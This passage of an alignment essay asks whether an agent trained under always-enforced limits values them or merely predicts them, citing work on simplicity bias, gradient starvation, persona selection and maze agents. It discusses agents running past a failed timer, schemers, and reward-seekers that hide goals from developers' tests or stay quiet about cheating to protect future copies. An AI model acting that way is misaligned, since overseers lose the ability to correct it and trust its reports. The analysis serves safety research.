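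Carlsmith roughly compares the two effects. Ten extra steps of reasoning would use about 0.1% of the computation in a network that can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps. Representing a concept as complex as honesty might take at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but calls the estimate hazy and thinks both effects could be too small to matter. For instance, a model with a memory could store the result of its reasoning instead of repeating it each time.

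If each bit took one parameter, dropping a 10-bit clause that states the limit would free ten parameters in a trillion, which could hardly improve the agent's score. Simplicity can therefore favour a goal without the limit only if training is biased towards simple solutions even when they earn no extra reward.

How much a goal without a limit slows an agent depends on how the agent plans. An agent that compares every sequence of upgrades and production has 32 plans to check for five steps and 512 for nine. Under time pressure, a planner that always looked nine steps ahead would lose to one that stopped at five. But the limit-predicting agent can look up when the run will end and search no further, so it needs only one extra piece of information. Speed pressure discourages an agent from thinking about steps after the cut-off, but the agent can still want units from those steps.

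Checking in each episode whether the timer has failed could still slow the limit-predicting agent. The timer never fails in training, so the check takes time and gains nothing. Speed pressure might remove the check and leave the goal in place. The resulting agent would still plan for five steps, but it would keep producing if it were still running at step 6.

Hubinger expects simple but slow algorithms to become more favoured as models grow, because larger models have more computation available to run them. Developers can counter this by tightening time limits, though Carlsmith warns that doing so may also make the models less capable.

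### Measuring the preference for simplicity

The best direct measurements come from small networks that learn to classify inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. They drew 100 million random settings of an untrained ten-layer network's weights and recorded which function each setting produced. They measured a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed.

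The probability of each function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as in the 2⁻ᴸ rule. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in the standard network the two effects nearly cancelled, so the network was about as likely to produce a function of one level of complexity as of another. Choosing uniformly at random from all the functions would almost always have produced a complex one. The result is therefore an empirical answer to the counting argument for overfitting.

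Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The standard network did far better when the target was simple. The function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target, so it sometimes left out some of the target's complications.

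To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by giving the initial weights a much wider spread. The simplest functions were still around 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but they were so few that the network now mostly produced complex functions. It also generalised much worse on simple targets. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also did worse when their initial weights had a wider spread.

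Language models are transformers, a different kind of network, but researchers have found a similar preference in them. They often measure it by *sensitivity*, how readily a function's output changes when one part of its input changes. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that transformers prefer low-sensitivity functions so strongly that they can fail to learn a function from inputs containing random errors. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) follows up by varying the amount of data and training, and compares transformers with simpler networks.

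*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights have this preference. For long enough inputs, there is always some input where changing any single bit leaves the output the same. In experiments, transformers learned FIRST, a function that returns the first bit, at practical input lengths, although the theory predicts that they should be practically unable to. So even a proven preference may not predict what training produces. A budget counter is similar because one small part of a long input has to determine whether the agent stops. Transformers can evidently learn such a rule from examples, but an always-enforced limit provides no examples of stopping at zero.

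The preference also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it largely to the activation functions, the simple operations that a network applies to its internal signals. Training can strengthen the preference. Many training algorithms keep a network's weights small by shrinking them all slightly at every update, and according to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping the weights small in itself amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs.

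Weights can keep shrinking even when every rival goal earns 9 units. Suppose the stop-valuing agent's penalty for late steps depends on weights that do nothing else. The penalty never affects a training run, so reward does nothing to maintain those weights and they gradually shrink. The value the agent places on a unit persists because the agent uses it in every episode. This is perhaps the most concrete way simplicity could remove a limit from a goal. However, the same process would equally shrink any separate weights for exploiting a broken timer, and it wouldn't remove a penalty whose weights also served another purpose.

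### From classifiers to agents

These results support the idea that networks prefer simple functions, but that is far from showing that they prefer simple goals. Mingard and colleagues trained their networks on about half of a set of inputs and tested them on the rest. Step 6 differs from those held-back inputs because no training run could have included it. An agent in reinforcement learning also influences which situations it trains on, whereas a classifier receives a fixed set. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models comes from other preferences, which the training algorithm introduces.

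The experiments also measure the complexity of everything a network does, and a simple goal can lead to complicated behaviour. When both agents learn at the start that the timer is faulty, the limit-predicting agent switches from two upgrades to four, while the compliance-valuing agent makes its usual five moves and then stops. The compliance-valuing agent's goal is longer, but its behaviour up to step 5 doesn't depend on whether the timer works, so a preference for low sensitivity could favour this agent. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that networks are unlikely to scheme, since a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

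If the agent discovers the fault only at step 6, the same preference favours continuing instead. The machine is still at rate 3, the agent has just produced three times in a row, and only the clock has changed, so the least sensitive response is to produce again. The measured preference for simple functions could therefore favour stopping or continuing depending on when the agent discovers the fault, although the goals are the same length in both cases.

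Experiments on agents have so far done little to settle whether simplicity favours a goal without a limit. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally short, so comparing their lengths would not have predicted the agent's choice.

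## Whether predicting the limit makes valuing it unnecessary

Comparing the lengths of goals ignores that an agent may already predict when it will be stopped. At the five-step machine, the limit-predicting agent has to predict that production ends after step 5, or it would upgrade too often. With this prediction, it makes 9 units, the most possible. A dislike of late steps would not change its moves or increase its reward, so there is no training signal to add one. On this reuse argument, the agent's prediction already produces the behaviour that valuing the limit would produce.

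Predicting a limit could also make it easier to value. An agent that can predict its limit already represents it, and its goal can refer to that representation, so the agent has most of what it needs to value the limit.

### Prediction as a substitute for value

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes two similar possibilities for a trained network that plans towards a goal of its own. Information about what training rewards can shape the network's goal (internalisation) or enter its model of the world (modelling). Once the network has modelled what earns reward and acts on it, training puts much less pressure on its goal to change. Modelling may also be faster, because ordinary training adjusts a network only slightly after each mistake, whereas a capable network can work out a lot within a single attempt. If the prompt states the limit, the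 agent can model it just by reading the prompt.

The paper draws this distinction while discussing deception, where a network performs well only until it is free to pursue something else. Such a network needs a goal that extends across training updates, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the selection pressure will eventually end. The limit-predicting agent only has to predict that the run ends after step 5, so the reuse argument assumes much less about an agent than the deception argument does.

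However, an agent can plan well without predicting the cut-off. Suppose the stop-valuing agent wrongly expects nine steps. Using all nine would make 25 units but incur 40 in penalties for late steps, so the agent still upgrades twice and stops after step 5, as it would if it had predicted the cut-off correctly.

A small calculation shows how the two can replace each other. Let *w* be the weight that the agent's goal gives to a unit made after step 5, from 0 for no value to 1 for full value. Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's view, that the run continues to step 9. When the agent plans, a late unit counts for *w* × *q*, and the best plans are worth:

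| Upgrades before step 5 | Value of the plan | Best when *wq* is | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 + 20*wq* | above 0.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 + 16*wq* | between 0.25 and 0.75 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 + 12*wq* | below 0.25 | 9 |

An untrained agent might start with *q* and *w* both at 1 and earn 5. Its reward rises as their product falls, until the product is below 0.25. The agent could get there by lowering either one to 0.2 and leaving the other at 1. If the timer then fails and the agent knows it, *q* is 1 in both cases. An agent that had lowered *q* still gives late units full value and upgrades four times, while one that had lowered *w* gives them a weight of 0.2 and upgrades only twice.

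The reuse argument therefore depends on the prediction forming first, and there is some reason to expect that it will. Every episode ends after step 5, however well the agent plans, so a component that learns to predict what happens next gets evidence about the cut-off each time. Reward affects *w* only while the agent is still making plans that are too long. But if the agent learns only from reward, it has no separate source of evidence for its prediction, so neither the prediction nor *w* has this advantage.

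### A goal that points to the limit

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also describes a network whose goal changes to "point to" its model of what training rewards. The compliance-valuing agent has a goal of this form: it wants units and dislikes each step after whichever limit is in force. The model has to exist before the goal can point to it, so predicting the limit might be a step towards valuing it.

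Carlsmith gives reasons to think that pointing a goal at a concept the model has already learnt takes very few extra parameters. Wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may be a harder concept to learn than pleasure. But for someone who has learnt both, aiming at one need not take more mental machinery than aiming at the other. As a rough bound, a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts could give each its own 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a goal could then refer to any of them with 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith doubts that networks contain labels and pointers like this, and suggests that training might instead reuse the parameters that already represent a concept.

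The pointer's small size still isn't a reason for training to add it. If the agent already makes 9 units, reward does nothing to set the pointer's 50 parameters. The pointer would have to be useful in some other way, such as by reducing the agent's computation.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that training can reduce the computation a network needs by building useful intermediate aims into its goal. For example, because humans are averse to pain, a child doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. This works best when the intermediate aim reliably leads to reward, and staying within an always-enforced limit does so very reliably. At the machine, the reduction would be tiny, but in a long software task, working out what would be lost if the budget ran out halfway through could take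 substantial computation. An agent that simply preferred to finish within budget could skip it.

Even then, the goal might refer to the wrong thing. In training, the limit the operator set always coincides with the moment when the agent expects to be cut off. Suppose the agent dislikes acting after the moment when it expects to be cut off. When it learns that the timer won't stop it until step 9, that moment moves from step 5 to step 9. The agent then upgrades four times and makes 25 units, exactly like the limit-predicting agent, even though its goal includes a limit. To stop at step 5, its goal would have to refer to the limit the operator set, and training doesn't favor that goal when the limit is always enforced.

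Both arguments assume that goals and predictions are separate parts of the agent. The reuse argument also assumes that a prediction can improve the agent's plans without changing its goal, and the pointer argument assumes that the goal can easily draw on the agent's predictions. A network may not be organised in a way that fits either argument.

### Blocking and gradient starvation

Research on animal learning offers a precedent for the idea that one solution can prevent another from forming. The psychologist Leon Kamin gave rats a burst of white noise followed by a shock, and later gave them the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. *Selectivity in associative learning* explains that animals in such experiments show a *blocking effect*: they respond only weakly to the second cue, even though it has been paired with the outcome. *Classical Conditioning* mentions signs that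 the animal notices the second cue but learns that it is redundant.

The standard explanation is that animals learn from surprise. *How common is a common error term?* gives the formula of the Rescorla–Wagner model:

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*).

Here *V* is how strongly the animal associates a cue with the shock, and Δ*V* is the change in *V* after one trial. Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, and *λ* is the maximum total strength the shock can support. *α* is the learning rate for the cue, and *β* is the learning rate for the shock.

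Suppose *λ* is 1 and the noise has already reached 0.9. When the light joins it, only 0.1 remains to be learnt. If the two cues have equal learning rates, they split it equally, and the light ends at 0.05. If they had appeared together from the start, each would have ended at 0.5. A more noticeable cue has a higher learning rate, as *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains, so it would take a larger share of what remained.

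Psychologists disagree about how robust blocking is. Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that their methods may explain the failures, for example because they used only one control procedure. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* also found no blocking among adults in a virtual maze, and notes that three recent models predict little or none when the cues are similar. A prediction and a value may be similar in this way if they draw on the same representation of a limit. But Kamin's cues both predicted the same shock, so the experiments are only an analogy for competition between a prediction and a value.

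*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) provides closer evidence from neural networks trained to classify examples. When a network learns one feature quickly, it soon classifies most examples correctly using that feature alone. Those examples then contribute very little to further updates, and the network may never learn other features that would also have helped.

In their simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units separates two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line can separate the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, with only a small gap on either side, the network relies only on the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard ways of preventing overfitting changed this.

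Pezeshki and colleagues also prove a version of the effect. If two features overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two features, two classes and a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. Networks can also neglect useful features in other ways. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives a linear example, outside the proof's assumptions, in which ordinary training neglects a perfectly reliable feature.

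These results concern classifiers, but policy-gradient training can also lose its training signal. If every attempt at the machine earns 9, subtracting the average leaves each with a score of 0, and the update is zero. If the agent has learnt to expect the cut-off, so that *q* is 0.2, it earns 9 with *w* still at 1, and the reward does not push *w* down.

The same mechanism protects a value that forms first. If *w* has already fallen to 0.2, the agent earns 9 even while it expects nine steps, so reward doesn't lead it to correct the prediction. A later prediction of the cut-off wouldn't push *w* back up either. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that maze agents' existing values held back new ones, which they connect with gradient starvation. Blocking therefore favours whichever the agent learns first, the prediction or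 the value.

Pezeshki and colleagues reduce starvation by penalising large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident and leaves some error for other features to correct. The counterpart for a limit would be a timer so unreliable that predicting it left some error for valuing the limit to correct, but then the limit would no longer be always-enforced.

### Where different architectures store a cut-off

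Some agents have a separate component for predicting the end of an episode. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes one such agent, DreamerV3. Its world model simulates possible futures. A critic network estimates how much reward will follow from each simulated state, and an actor network learns to choose actions that lead to high returns.

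The world model has one predictor for reward and another for whether the episode continues. Leaving out some detail, DreamerV3 calculates the return from a state as

*r* + *γc* × (the return expected from the next state),

where *r* is the predicted reward, *γ* is a discount factor of 0.997, and *c* is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At step 5 of the machine task, *c* is 0 and the return is 3, whatever the critic expects of step 6. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains why an agent of this kind needs the second predictor. Without it, the agent may try to maximise reward in states that it can't reach because the episode will have ended.

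This design suits the reuse argument well. The continue predictor learns from how episodes end, so it can learn the cut-off however well the agent performs. The reward predictor only has to learn that a unit is worth 1. In theory, the result looks like an agent that predicts the limit.

But the cut-off also affects the critic, which learns from returns that already include *c*, and the actor, which learns from the critic. The actor chooses each action from the current state, without planning ahead. If the timer broke and an engineer corrected only the continue predictor, the actor would therefore keep upgrading twice until it had trained on new imagined futures. What it then learnt would depend on how much reward the world model predicted for step 6, where it has no data. The reward predictor would probably predict 3 units, as in its data at rate 3, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

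A *model-free* agent has no world model, though it may have a critic. With the machine at rate 3, an accurate critic gives values of 9, 6 and 3 at steps 3, 4 and 5. The 3 at step 5 could mean that no more units are coming, or that later units don't count. The critic stores only one number for each state, and that number doesn't distinguish *w* from *q*, so there may be no separate prediction for a goal to reuse or refer to.

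The developer chooses whether the critic takes the cut-off into account. When a time limit is only a convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend training the critic as if the episode continued. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) lists this choice among the design decisions that affect how simulated robots learn to move, and adds that developers often overlook it or leave it undocumented. Someone who knows only that a robot's training episodes ended after 1,000 steps can't tell whether its critic learnt to expect no reward afterwards.

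A language-model agent usually has none of these divisions. The same network predicts outcomes, evaluates options and writes the next action. If a countdown appears in the prompt, the network probably represents the remaining budget, but that representation could affect its actions in many ways at once. An expectation of being stopped, a preference for finishing, and knowledge that people usually hurry near a deadline might all contribute, with no clear boundary between them.

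Carlsmith considers the possibility that a model is a tangle of heuristics, habits of attention and impulses. If it was trained in short episodes, most of these would concern results within an episode, and redirecting them all towards longer-term results would be harder than removing a time limit from a single, separate goal. By the same reasoning, an agent that developed all its skills within a budget might use extra time poorly, even if it had no objection to taking it. It might wander or repeat itself after the limit, where the limit-predicting agent would carry out a better plan.

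### Wrapping up before an expected limit

A *context window* is the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. Anthropic's account of building software with long-running agents describes "context anxiety", in which some models wrap up their work too early as they approach the point where they predict the window will end. The tendency was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Engineers tried compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so the same agent can continue, but this wasn't enough. A reset did work, in which a new agent started with an empty window and notes from the previous one.

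Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and the engineers dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the slightly stronger claim that the behaviour "was gone" in that model.

Sonnet 4.5 changed course before anything stopped it, so it was evidently acting on a limit it expected. An agent that only predicts the limit has good reason to do the same, since a tidy partial result is usually worth more than work that breaks off. An agent that values staying within its limit would also wrap up, and so would one that had picked up a habit of concluding when a conversation grows long.

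The failure of compaction doesn't settle which explanation is right. The agent may not have realised how much room the summary had freed, or it may have realised this and kept wrapping up anyway. A reset would help in either case because it removes the long conversation. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could convince the agent that the window had doubled in size. If the agent had wrapped up only because it expected to run out of room, it should return to the full task. The test wouldn't show how the agent treats an operator's budget that it is free to exceed, because a model can't choose to exceed its context window.

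### Estimating how much budget a task needs

To plan around a limit, an agent has to predict when it will be stopped and how much it can finish by then. At the machine, the second prediction is simple arithmetic, but in real tasks it can be the harder of the two. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on it, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models worked in four environments. They solved Sokoban puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets, answered questions by searching for documents, fixed bugs in real software, and managed a simulated warehouse with limits on cost, time and storage. Lin and colleagues first recorded each model attempting a task with no budget limit. They then replayed the attempt to the same model, one turn at a time, and asked how much more budget it would need to finish. The model could give a lower and an upper bound or declare the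 task impossible. Asking during a replay kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models more often underestimated than overestimated how much more of the budget they would need. In attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt.

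Models that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at estimating. In the search environment, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but its bounds contained the true figure 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and its bounds contained the true figure 36.5% of the time.

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make estimates for Sokoban. Imitating correct answers raised its accuracy at judging whether an attempt would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Its bounds improved much less, containing the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after imitation and reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues report 47% as the ceiling. Very wide bounds covered the true cost over 90% of the time but were too vague to be very useful. The same model reached 56.7% in the search environment and 78.5% for warehouse costs, so 47%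 isn't a ceiling for agents in general.

An agent with a countdown can know exactly how much budget remains and still misjudge how much it needs, so the study doesn't show that agents fail to predict their cut-off. The models' estimates also had no effect on their actions, so a model might plan better than its stated estimates suggest. Still, the results make it doubtful that current agents plan accurately around limits. The reuse argument and the claim that rival agents earn equal reward both depend on such planning.

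Poor estimates lower an agent's reward, but they don't necessarily distinguish an agent that values compliance from one that only predicts the limit. Suppose an agent can attempt a full report worth 10 or a short one worth 6. The short report always fits the time limit, while the full one fits 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. An agent that believes the full report has a 90% chance of fitting expects 9 and chooses it, but averages only 4. An agent that values compliance and has the same belief makes the same choice, because the timer will prevent any overrun. Training can improve both agents' estimates without favouring either goal.

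A different value can help if the agent is only mildly overoptimistic. If it believes that its chance of finishing the full report in time is 65%, it expects 6.5 and still chooses that report. If it also dislikes being cut off mid-task, by an amount worth 5, the full report is worth only 6.5 − 0.35 × 5 = 4.75 to it, so it writes the short one and earns 6. This dislike makes up for a poor estimate, so training could strengthen it. The agent would then wrap up early near an expected limit, much as Sonnet 4.5 did. But if it learnt that the timer had failed, it would have no interruption to avoid and could start the full report and carry on past the limit.

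## How earlier training shapes which representation forms

If the representation an agent learns first holds back the other, then what the agent knows before it encounters its first enforced limit matters. An agent that starts from random weights knows nothing about limits, whereas one built on a language model starts with concepts of deadlines, permission and duty, because it has learnt to predict text in which students put down their pens when the exam ends, contractors ask before going over budget and employees stay late to finish a job.

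Such an agent can represent a deadline without having been trained with a timer. If the prompt for the machine task mentions a 5-step limit, the agent can already represent both the prediction that the run will end after step 5 and the norm that it ought to stop then. Reward mostly changes how much each of these influences its actions.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Earlier training can determine which representation forms only if reinforcement learning preserves much of what the model already learned. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that it often does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success, and trained copies to imitate supplied answers. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task. After reinforcement learning, the model did almost as well as before on unrelated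 benchmarks, whereas imitation made it forget a lot, especially when the new task was maths.

Their explanation is that a model learning from its own attempts can only reinforce things it already sometimes does. Suppose a network has to say whether a handwritten digit is even, and any even label counts as correct. Shown a 4, it answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "7" 20%. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop "7" and keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Someone writing labels for it to imitate might instead choose "2" every time, which is equally correct but much further from the network's original answers.

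Shenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind and measured the distance by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The distance a network had moved on the digit task predicted almost perfectly how much it had forgotten about another task, recognising clothes. The relationship was weaker in language models but still clear. When the researchers trained the network to imitate the nearest fully correct set of labels, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning protects earlier learning because it tends to keep the network close to where it started.

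This doesn't directly favour either kind of agent. The distance covers only the new task, and the compliance-valuing and limit-predicting agents take the same actions throughout training, so their actions are equally far from the starting model's. The result about forgetting matters more, because a small change on the new task tends to preserve behaviour outside it, including what an agent does after its timer fails. A model that would have stopped at a stated limit before reinforcement learning may well still do so afterwards. That is an extrapolation, since the benchmarks covered things like general knowledge, coding and following instructions, and none tested what a model does when its budget runs out.

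### A character that respects limits

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes a way to predict what a language model carries over from text. During *pre-training*, when the model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. *Post-training*, which makes the model an assistant, then refines one character, the Assistant. That character's traits largely explain how the AI system behaves.

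On this view, we can predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would respond that way. This helps explain why models trained to write insecure code began expressing a wish to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is probably malicious or careless in other ways. Training on the same code didn't have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code.

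A conscientious worker would upgrade the machine twice and produce for three steps before being cut off, and so would an ambitious one who knew when the power goes off. The cut-off is imposed from outside, so it reveals nothing about the character. The Assistant's other traits would then have to decide what happens at step 6. Developers generally train assistants to be honest and to follow instructions, and a character with those traits would probably respect a stated budget even if nobody enforced it. This favours the compliance-valuing agent over the limit-predicting one. It also favours the compliance-valuing agent over the stop-valuing one, because few characters care about step 5 for its own sake.

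The wording of the prompt could then matter even if the timer and the rewards stay the same. Suppose one developer asks the agent to finish within 5 steps, and another tells it to keep working until the timer stops it. The same moves would be evidence of an obedient character in the first case, but little evidence of any attitude to limits in the second. If the persona selection model is right, the first agent should be more likely to stop on its own if the timer fails.

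But not all text about people favours stopping. Writers often admire a character who works through the night to finish something important, but rarely one who spends the company's money without asking. So an agent might respect a spending cap more than a deadline. Marks and colleagues also note that characters in fiction are rarely comfortable with being turned off or modified. They suggest adding stories about AI characters who are comfortable with this to the training text. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to pre-training shifted the finished assistant's behaviour in the same direction. This is good evidence that text can affect later conduct, though the experiment wasn't about limits.

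Marks and colleagues describe a model that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. Researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion is as detectable inside models with only pre-training as in models with post-training, which fits the claim that post-training mostly draws on representations that already exist. Comparing how these two kinds of model represent "I am allowed to continue" and "I am able to continue" would bear more directly on limits.

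Marks and colleagues would count behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona as evidence against their model. An agent that always stopped at 12,000 tokens, whatever budget the prompt stated, would be an example. It would also count against the model if several copies, given very different characters and all trained under the same timer, reacted identically when the timer failed.

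The persona selection model is hard to test because it can accommodate a lot of odd behaviour. When an assistant says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is portraying a knowledgeable character badly, as a novelist might mistakenly give a scientist a wrong fact. Similarly, when an agent overruns its token budget, the network could be portraying a character who respects the limit but miscounting the tokens. A fair test would therefore use a limit that is easy to track, such as five tool calls.

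Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They expect that much more post-training could build goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character, although they didn't find their character-based account a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Pretraining text could matter less for an agent that spends most of its training under enforced limits.

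### Values that survive a second round of training

Rerunning a language model's pre-training a hundred times to see how it affects limits would be extremely expensive. Brown and Young did something comparable with small maze agents, which start from random weights, so everything they learn comes from the experimenters' training. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing a goal object with a colour and a shape. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

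Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents and brought the total in the main analysis to 108. To see what the agents had come to value, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They used 276 of these test environments, with 100 episodes in each, and some included a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

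Each agent's choices were consistent with each other, even though training had never rewarded a preference between the objects in these pairs. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, and used the scores to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of cases. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object. These scores don't test how well an agent's training history predicts its choices.

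Values from the first stage often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. Existing values also inhibited new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more. Because it could already find the new goal by looking for red, it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

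Brown and Young explain both effects with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. Instead of simulating a network with 4.8 million parameters, it simulates training on ten numbers that stand for what the agent values:

1. Give each colour and shape a value, calculated from the ten numbers, and let an object's value *v* be the sum of the values of its colour and shape.
2. Let the probability that the agent reaches a lone object, instead of wandering until the episode ends, be e*ᵛ*/(1 + e*ᵛ*). A higher value makes success more likely.
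3. Simulate the first stage by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers in whichever direction most increases success on the training goal. A term that rewards some randomness keeps *v* from growing for ever, so it settles near a fixed target.
4. Start the second stage from the numbers that the first stage produced, and repeat the process with the new goal.
5. Use the final values to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

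Before doing this, Brown and Young fit 57 settings to the observed choices of all the agents together. Most of these describe how quickly the agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. Crosses were the easiest feature to learn to value, and black, which was also the wall colour, was the hardest.

A simplified example shows where persistence and inhibition come from. It applies the arithmetic of blocking in animal learning to values, and assumes that all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other. The target is 1.4 and every value starts at 0. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7, so training on it in the second stage splits the remaining 0.7 equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what cross would have reached if the agent had trained on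 the red cross alone. Diamond stays at 0.7 because the second stage never adjusts it.

The full method correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time on the data used to fit it. A version that used only the last training stage was correct 77.28% of the time, so earlier training matters. But a version that used both stages and ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, at 87.10%. Order had an effect when two goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation, which weakens the case that the outcome depends only on which representation forms first.

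Suppose earlier training has led an agent to add 0.5 to the value of any run that stays within its limit. If the limit is always enforced, every option gets the extra 0.5, so reward neither strengthens nor weakens this preference. It could still affect what the agent does the first time the timer fails.

This calculation differs greatly from the experiments, though. An agent can see a red cross and walk towards it, whereas a limit is a condition on when to stop. Brown and Young's method adds up the values of separate features, but "producing is good before the deadline and bad after it" depends on a combination of an action and a time. Their agents also used one kind of network and one learning algorithm, with a single random seed for each agent and no language. Most importantly, the experiments compare one value with another. They don't show what happens when a prediction could produce the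 same behaviour as a value, which is the question for limits.

### Reward on this episode or on every episode

Earlier training might also affect how widely an agent's goal extends. A *reward-seeker* is a model that has come to want reward itself. An on-episode reward-seeker cares only about reward in its current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker cares about reward more broadly, for example the reward of every copy that runs on the same weights. When a limit ends the episode, this difference closely resembles the one between wanting units by step 5 and wanting units at any time.

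A 2026 analysis of these two motivations argues that language models may start out with the broader one. Text usually refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its running copies were one individual, and developers often train a consistent character across all of them. If most of this happens before reinforcement learning, a model that starts to want reward may count the reward of other copies as its own.

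Training might then do little to narrow the goal. If every episode is isolated from the others, caring about other copies doesn't reduce the model's reward, just as wanting later units carries no penalty at a machine that the software wipes after every run.

When episodes interact, training again puts pressure on models that seek reward beyond the current episode. Suppose one episode rewards a model for solving a task, and a separate episode rewards it for honestly reporting any cheating in the first. An on-episode reward-seeker confesses because that earns reward in the current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might keep quiet so that developers don't remove a trick that future copies could use, and would lose reward for it. Similarly, if several copies work on one codebase and each is rewarded only for its own part, helping another copy takes time away from rewarded work.

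The pressure may narrow the model's goal to the current episode, or the model may learn to hide the broader goal during training, which the analysis calls goal-guarding. Narrowing seems easier in one respect, because the two goals are so similar that a small change in what the model counts as itself could be enough. A model with the broader goal would also be constantly tempted to help other copies, so it would often reveal that goal before it learnt to hide it. But a reward-seeker already pays close attention to how developers grade it, which is much of what hiding requires. Developers' tests would also tend to miss a well-hidden goal.

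For models deployed in the near future, and considering only these three types, the author tentatively assigns a probability of 55% to on-episode reward-seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that guard their goals, and 20% to those that don't. These are personal judgements, based partly on guesses that near-future models won't be good at goal-guarding and that training episodes will interact more than they do now.

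People disagree about whether current models seek reward. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that a model seeking reward in every episode would be much less useful in everyday work than the models people use, because it would keep trying strategies that work only in training. A reply objects that this argument relies too heavily on one person's experience, and that other users have had quite different experiences.

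Even if we accepted the credences, we couldn't infer from them how likely an agent is to stop at a limit. If its timer failed, an on-episode reward-seeker would do whatever it expected the developer to score. If it thought only units made by step 5 counted, it would be as indifferent to the later steps as the time-bounded agent. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might stop on time to avoid retraining, or might carry on because it expected a higher score for all copies. Whether each agent stops depends at least as much on its beliefs about the grading as on how many episodes it cares about.

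### When reward and bias act together

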